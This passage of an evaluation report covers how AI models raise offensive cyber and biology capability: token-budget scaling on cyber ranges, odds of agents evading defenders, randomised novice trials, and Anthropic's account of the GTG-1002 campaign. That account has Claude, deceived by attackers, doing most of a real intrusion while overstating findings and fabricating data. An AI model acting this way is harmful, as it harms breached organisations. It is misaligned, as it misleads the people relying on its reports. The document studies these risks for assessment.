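| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-answering tests, where a model can finish an attempt quickly. On TerminalBench, the closest of the five to hacking, ten runs beat one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and some did slightly worse. The scores for ten runs assume that somebody can recognise the successful one.

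*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks where solutions differ in quality instead of simply passing or failing. It measures progress in Elo, the rating system used in chess, over budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. With independent attempts, ten times the budget always adds 400 points. If one side draws ten solutions and the other draws one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first side, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. The long agent runs kept improving over the whole range, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank. At some point, starting again can therefore be better than continuing.

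Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this dip in their results.

If success follows AISI's illustrative line and every run uses its full budget, an attacker uses the fewest tokens per success with a budget of about 2.9 million tokens per run, even though only 8% of attempts succeed. Each success then takes about 37 million tokens on average, compared with 167 million at the 50-million-token budget. But these successes would mostly be on easy tasks, so making many short attempts suits a criminal who will accept any victim and is much less useful against one well-protected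 target.

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of these models completed The Last Ones in that comparison, so the cheaper runs had not yet made a successful attack cheaper.

### Missing defenders and small samples

AISI's earlier ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy runs automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responds to what it detects. In a defended network, the extra steps in a long run that raise an agent's score on a range could also get it caught. If each command had a 0.5% chance of alerting a defender who could stop the attack, an agent would get through 100 commands unnoticed about 61% of the time, but through 500 only about 8% of the time.

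*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which also tests agents on simulated networks, found that they left warning signs when facing defences and struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Newer models may be quieter, but Zero Energy didn't test that. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that its results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for this reason.

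The samples are also small. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The two versions of Mythos Preview scored 3 and 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. The Astra results are firmer, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least about 74%. However, all 12 runs used the same small network, which had no cloud services or real users. More runs on it wouldn't show how the models would do on a different network.

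### Whether biology and chemistry would scale in the same way

Extra test-time compute also helped on some chemistry and biology tasks. More reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score on MolecularIQ, and keeping the best of ten answers raised scores on Benchling's protocol tasks. But these results compare two settings on written questions, not a hundredfold range of budgets, so they can't show whether each doubling of the budget would bring the same gain, as it does in hacking.

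The closest subject in AISI's study is medicine, where going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the grading may have left no room for higher scores, or the agent program may not have suited the task. AISI's broader explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and may help less where feedback is absent, slow or unreliable.

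On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit answers added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. A person planning an experiment usually doesn't find out whether the plan is right until the experiment is over.

Laboratory feedback is slow as well. Irregular's agents could take 1,000 turns in one run. If each turn required a three-day experiment, a run of that length would take more than eight years. Running experiments in parallel would save time, but each one uses materials, and someone has to prepare and measure it. The results are also harder to interpret. A faulty command usually gives the same error each time, whereas an experiment can fail because of a bad plan, a contaminated sample or a handling error, and the agent may have to repeat it to find out which.

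A larger token budget wouldn't remove these delays, but it could help with work done on a computer, such as checking a DNA sequence or comparing synthesis routes with chemistry software, where an agent gets a result within seconds. Automated laboratories could extend this benefit to some physical work by making experiments quicker and more consistent, though cells would still take days to grow.

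## Trials with people and records of real misuse

In cyber ranges and written biology tests, a model works alone, and a program or an expert scores the result. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't. In 2025, models made novices several times more accurate on written biology questions but did not clearly help them finish a sequence of laboratory tasks or a complete cyberattack. None of the trials described below separates the effect of reasoning from everything else a model offers. According to a report on a real espionage campaign, a model did most of the hands-on work, but we can't tell from the report how much the attackers gained from using it.

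### From a test score to harm

A competent model contributes to harm only if it complies with the request, the user asks for the right things and recognises a good answer, and somebody then carries out the work, which may take manual skill, equipment and materials.

Suppose a model can produce the right answer 60% of the time and complies 90% of the time. The user gets that answer and recognises it in half of all cases, and can carry it out in one case out of ten. If these steps are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.7%. If reasoning training raises competence from 60% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 3.6%. The relative gain is still a third, but the absolute gain shrinks from 20 percentage points on a test to 0.9 points in practice. A trial would need about 5,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

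The steps in a real task are not independent. A better model's explanations may also be clearer, which would help the user carry out the procedure, or its mistakes may be more convincing. Only a trial with people can show the net effect.

| Evidence | Steps covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of a model | Competence | The user and the practical work |
| Refusal test | Compliance | Whether an answer would have been useful |
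| Agent on a cyber range | Competence and carrying out the attack | The user, real targets and live defenders |
| Novices answering questions or writing plans | Competence, compliance and the user's judgement, combined | Whether the plan would work |
| Novices in a laboratory | All the steps, combined | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |
| Report of real misuse | All the steps, in a case that somebody detected | What would have happened without the model |

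### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was the largest public trial of its kind when it appeared in February 2026. Earlier hands-on studies, such as the one in Romero-Severson's *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were small, short or both. The research organisation Active Site ran the new trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions.

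The participants attempted five tasks: measuring liquids with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no protocols, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All the participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

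The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three middle tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly (molecular cloning) and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The table shows the number of people who succeeded. The counts for single tasks follow from the published ratios and differences. A ratio above 1 means the group with models succeeded more often.

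| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

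Cell culture comes closest to a clear benefit. Its P value is 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and gives a lower value than a two-sided test would. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the benefit was statistically significant (51 of 64 succeeded, compared with 40 of 64). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

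### What nine completions can rule out

The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine completions. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have reduced the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval for the difference, which is more informative, runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence under these conditions. It can't rule out a doubling from 6.6% to about 13%, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

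Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial rules out a gain of 21.6 percentage points, but it doesn't rule out a 2.1-fold increase in the success rate. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a completion rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

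The researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimate that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit is the same as that of the main result by coincidence.

This estimate assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. Pipetting and cell culture account for 217 of the 279 successes, or 78%, so the estimate comes largely from the two easiest tasks. The assumption also raises the result for the three middle tasks to 1.32, although slightly fewer people with models than without completed them. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason to treat it as suggestive.

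Multiplying the gain of 1.42 on each task across a whole project would overstate how much models help a typical novice. For the three middle tasks, this would give a gain of 2.9, but only if the tasks were independent, and they were far from independent. If they had been, the success rates on the single tasks would imply about one full completion in the internet group and one or two in the other, instead of the actual five and four. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, but the same few capable people also seem to have done well at everything.

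### Where the novices got stuck

People with models got further even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. The probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. On cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

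In molecular cloning, people with models asked for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials no sooner than the other group, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The same weakness had appeared in written tests, where neither o1 nor the models tested with thinking on and off had clearly improved on cloning questions. A novice who can't tell that a sequence is wrong may find out only days later, when the experiment fails.

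Some of the difficulty was practical. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show healthy cells or sterile technique. Yet 55% of people without models succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. Much of that knowledge must be available online, in videos if not in text, so a model has less to add.

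The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. The researchers found that heavier users did no better at cell culture, and argue that this is evidence against a simple link between use and success. That evidence is weak because the interval includes up to a 2.7-fold increase in the odds of success with heavier use. Participants who were struggling may also have used the models more.

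The trial left out several obstacles that a real project would face, such as buying materials and equipping a laboratory. But participants couldn't study at home or ask an expert, as a determined person could, and they had only eight weeks.

### The models in the trial

Participants could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and switch between them. At the start these included OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the final few weeks. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Gemini 2.5 produced 33% and Claude 26%. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were probably a smaller obstacle than they would be for the public.

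The group therefore had both reasoning models, such as o3, and chat models, such as GPT-4.5. Comparing people by the model they preferred wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because those who chose o3 may have been more skilled or may have used it for harder problems. The trial shows how access to a range of models affected novices, but not which of the models' features helped.

### Novices working at a computer

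Most other trials replace laboratory work with written plans or questions. RAND and OpenAI published early such trials in 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, so they tested chat models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested novices with stronger models, first Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's trials found notable uplift on questions about acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

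Zhang and Knight's own study is larger and covers several models. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the rest had only the internet. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. They report this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

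On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. These effects are far larger than any in the laboratory trial, although both studies used models from about the same time. The most likely reason is that people in the laboratory trial had to make their answers work in practice, while the written tests required only an answer.

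The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background, who did the coding tasks and a long virology problem. All the results on the shorter written tests come from ten other people, who alternated between working with and without models. The effect is too large for this design to account for all of it, but ten people are a small sample for estimating how much a typical novice would gain.

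Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and on the tests of virology, pathogens and molecular biology the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts would probably have done better with more time, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model matches an expert.

The study also shows that novices using models can score well below the best model alone. On questions about molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Because the best model was picked afterwards, these gaps are larger than they would be for a user who doesn't know which model to trust. On the pathogen test, where the study gives the average model's score, novices using models scored level with the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam,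 novices using models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model's 21.1%, although a few participants had found questions from the test posted online.

Participants seem to have had trouble recognising a good answer. Most (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Even so, when people with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models. A person acting on such answers in a laboratory would often be confident in a plan that doesn't work.

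Models made no clear difference on the long virology problem, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, which they suggest removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding information rather than reasoning about it. But only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

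Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards did not hinder novices, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from a language model that labelled the participants' comments. People may have said nothing about safeguards because they never triggered any. The labels also seem unreliable, because the labelling model recorded refusals by an AI model for 22% of participants when they worked without one, almost the same share as when they had one.

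### No test of reasoning models against chat models

None of these trials randomly assigned some people to a reasoning model and others to a chat model, so comparing the RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 with those of 2025 can't show the effect of reasoning. By 2025 the models also had more knowledge, longer memories and web search, and the trials differed in participants, tasks and time limits. OpenAI's exercise with six biologists and o1 had no comparison group.

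A direct test would have three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a model whose thinking is switched off, and one with the same model thinking. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If thinking raised success at cell culture from 69%, the rate in Active Site's trial, to 79%, researchers would need about 300 people in each of the two groups with a model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If thinking raised completion of the three middle tasks from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 per group. A laboratory trial on that scale would be very expensive.

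Computer-based tasks would be much cheaper to test in this way. Each participant could answer some questions with the model's thinking on and others with it off, without knowing which setting was in use, so that differences in skill between people would matter less. Such a trial could show whether a model's better troubleshooting scores lead to better answers from its users, but not whether those users could then fix an experiment.

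### Hacking trials with human operators

Hacking trials avoid the cost of a laboratory, and some took place before reasoning models arrived. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 volunteers from Meta, half experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical jobs. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest chat model at the time. Everyone worked without the model first instead of being randomly assigned to work with or without it, so any improvement in the second hour could come from practice or an easier challenge, and fatigue could hide a real benefit.

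*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups attempted three complete attacks, each a chain of challenges. Access to models brought little clear benefit, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without a model, so the trial could hardly have detected a benefit on them. The later tasks in the biology trial had the same limitation.

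On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more. If each skill group made up half the participants, the standard error would be up to 11 points for each gain and up to 16 for the 13-point difference between them. The data are therefore compatible with equal gains, or with larger gains for people with technical skills.

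Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND suggests that the models gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. In Active Site's trial, people with models also began more tasks and got further, but they didn't complete the sequence more often. In both cases, the models seem to have helped people start more than they helped them finish.

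Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with a model, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both cover only people who succeeded. If a model helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have failed, their times raise the average for the group with models, and the comparison understates the benefit.

Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with models met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with a model, had to send three or more further messages. The trial doesn't show how many would have succeeded without refusals.

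A few months later, RAND tried the same challenges without human participants, using Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running Claude as an agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had been given eight hours. The instructions to the agent contained no real security knowledge, and the human overseer did little more than deal with programs that had stopped responding.

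The contrast suggests that much of the problem had come from using a model as a chatbot. A novice with a chatbot has to describe the situation, understand the advice, type the commands and report what happened, and can make a mistake at any of these steps. An agent does all of them itself. But the models were also newer, so RAND's result can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent program, from general progress or from better reasoning. In at least one solution, the model also had help from what a different model had left behind on the target.

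Competitions have more participants but no random assignment. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The teams with agents completed a significantly larger share, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose whether to use agents, and those able to set one up may already have been more skilled or committed.

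### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real attacks show what happens when attackers choose the targets and the tools, though they have no control group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

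Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence agencies. Anthropic bases the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which at their peak came several times a second, faster than a person could type them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

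People did less of the work but made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and decided what to take in the end. They also had to approve each move from exploring a network to attacking it, and any use of stolen passwords. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed results from one to the next. Most of the hacking tools were standard and freely available. The 80% to 90% share of the work done by the model therefore doesn't show how much of the campaign's success depended on the model.

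Anthropic says Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The password failures are surprising, because an agent can test a password by trying it. But this helps only if the model runs the test and reports the result accurately. Checking from inside a network whether a document is secret is harder, so a person may have to decide.

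Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign provides little evidence for that, since GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally organised. RAND's results with Claude Code support the claim better, although its targets were exercises with nobody defending them.

The campaign doesn't show what reasoning contributed. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the group used or what its thinking setting was. Claude kept track of its work over several days, which fits with the long runs that newer models manage on cyber ranges, but the attackers' software also stored the state of each attack.

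### What case reports can't show

The single case of GTG-1002 is enough to show that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion. Measuring uplift would also require knowing what the same group would have achieved without Claude, using the same standard tools and more staff. The report doesn't establish whether Claude saved the group money on break-ins it would have achieved anyway, or let it attack 30 organisations instead of, say, five.

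Case reports are also a selective sample. A developer can describe only the misuse it detects on its own service, and it is more likely to notice an operation that sends thousands of requests than a person who asks a few careful questions. It can't see what attackers do with a downloaded open model. Failed attempts may attract too little attention to be written up. Anthropic is the only source for its figures on GTG-1002, and its report contains no logs that outsiders could use to check them.

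More reports don't solve these problems, but they can show whether a method is spreading. Anthropic published a later account, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026, so GTG-1002 is an early example. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had broken into real computer systems during tests. These incidents show what agents can do outside a simulation, but they don't measure how much agents help a human attacker.

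In contrast to the individual cases, a broader study found that most of the cybercriminals it examined were struggling to make use of AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Researchers from three British universities studied discussions among cybercriminals in a database of more than 100 million forum posts. Most lacked the skills or resources to innovate. AI helped them most with disguising patterns that security systems look for and with running social media bots for harassment and fraud. Neither use requires the kind of long technical reasoning that hacking tests measure.

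The forum posts and the GTG-1002 report are compatible, because they concern different kinds of attackers. A state-sponsored group can pay people to build software around a model and check its output, while a typical forum member can't. Forum posts are also a biased sample, since criminals who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason not to discuss it. The posts may lag behind the technology too. RAND's novices struggled with chatbots in late 2025, but by April 2026 an agent that anyone could install was solving the same challenges.
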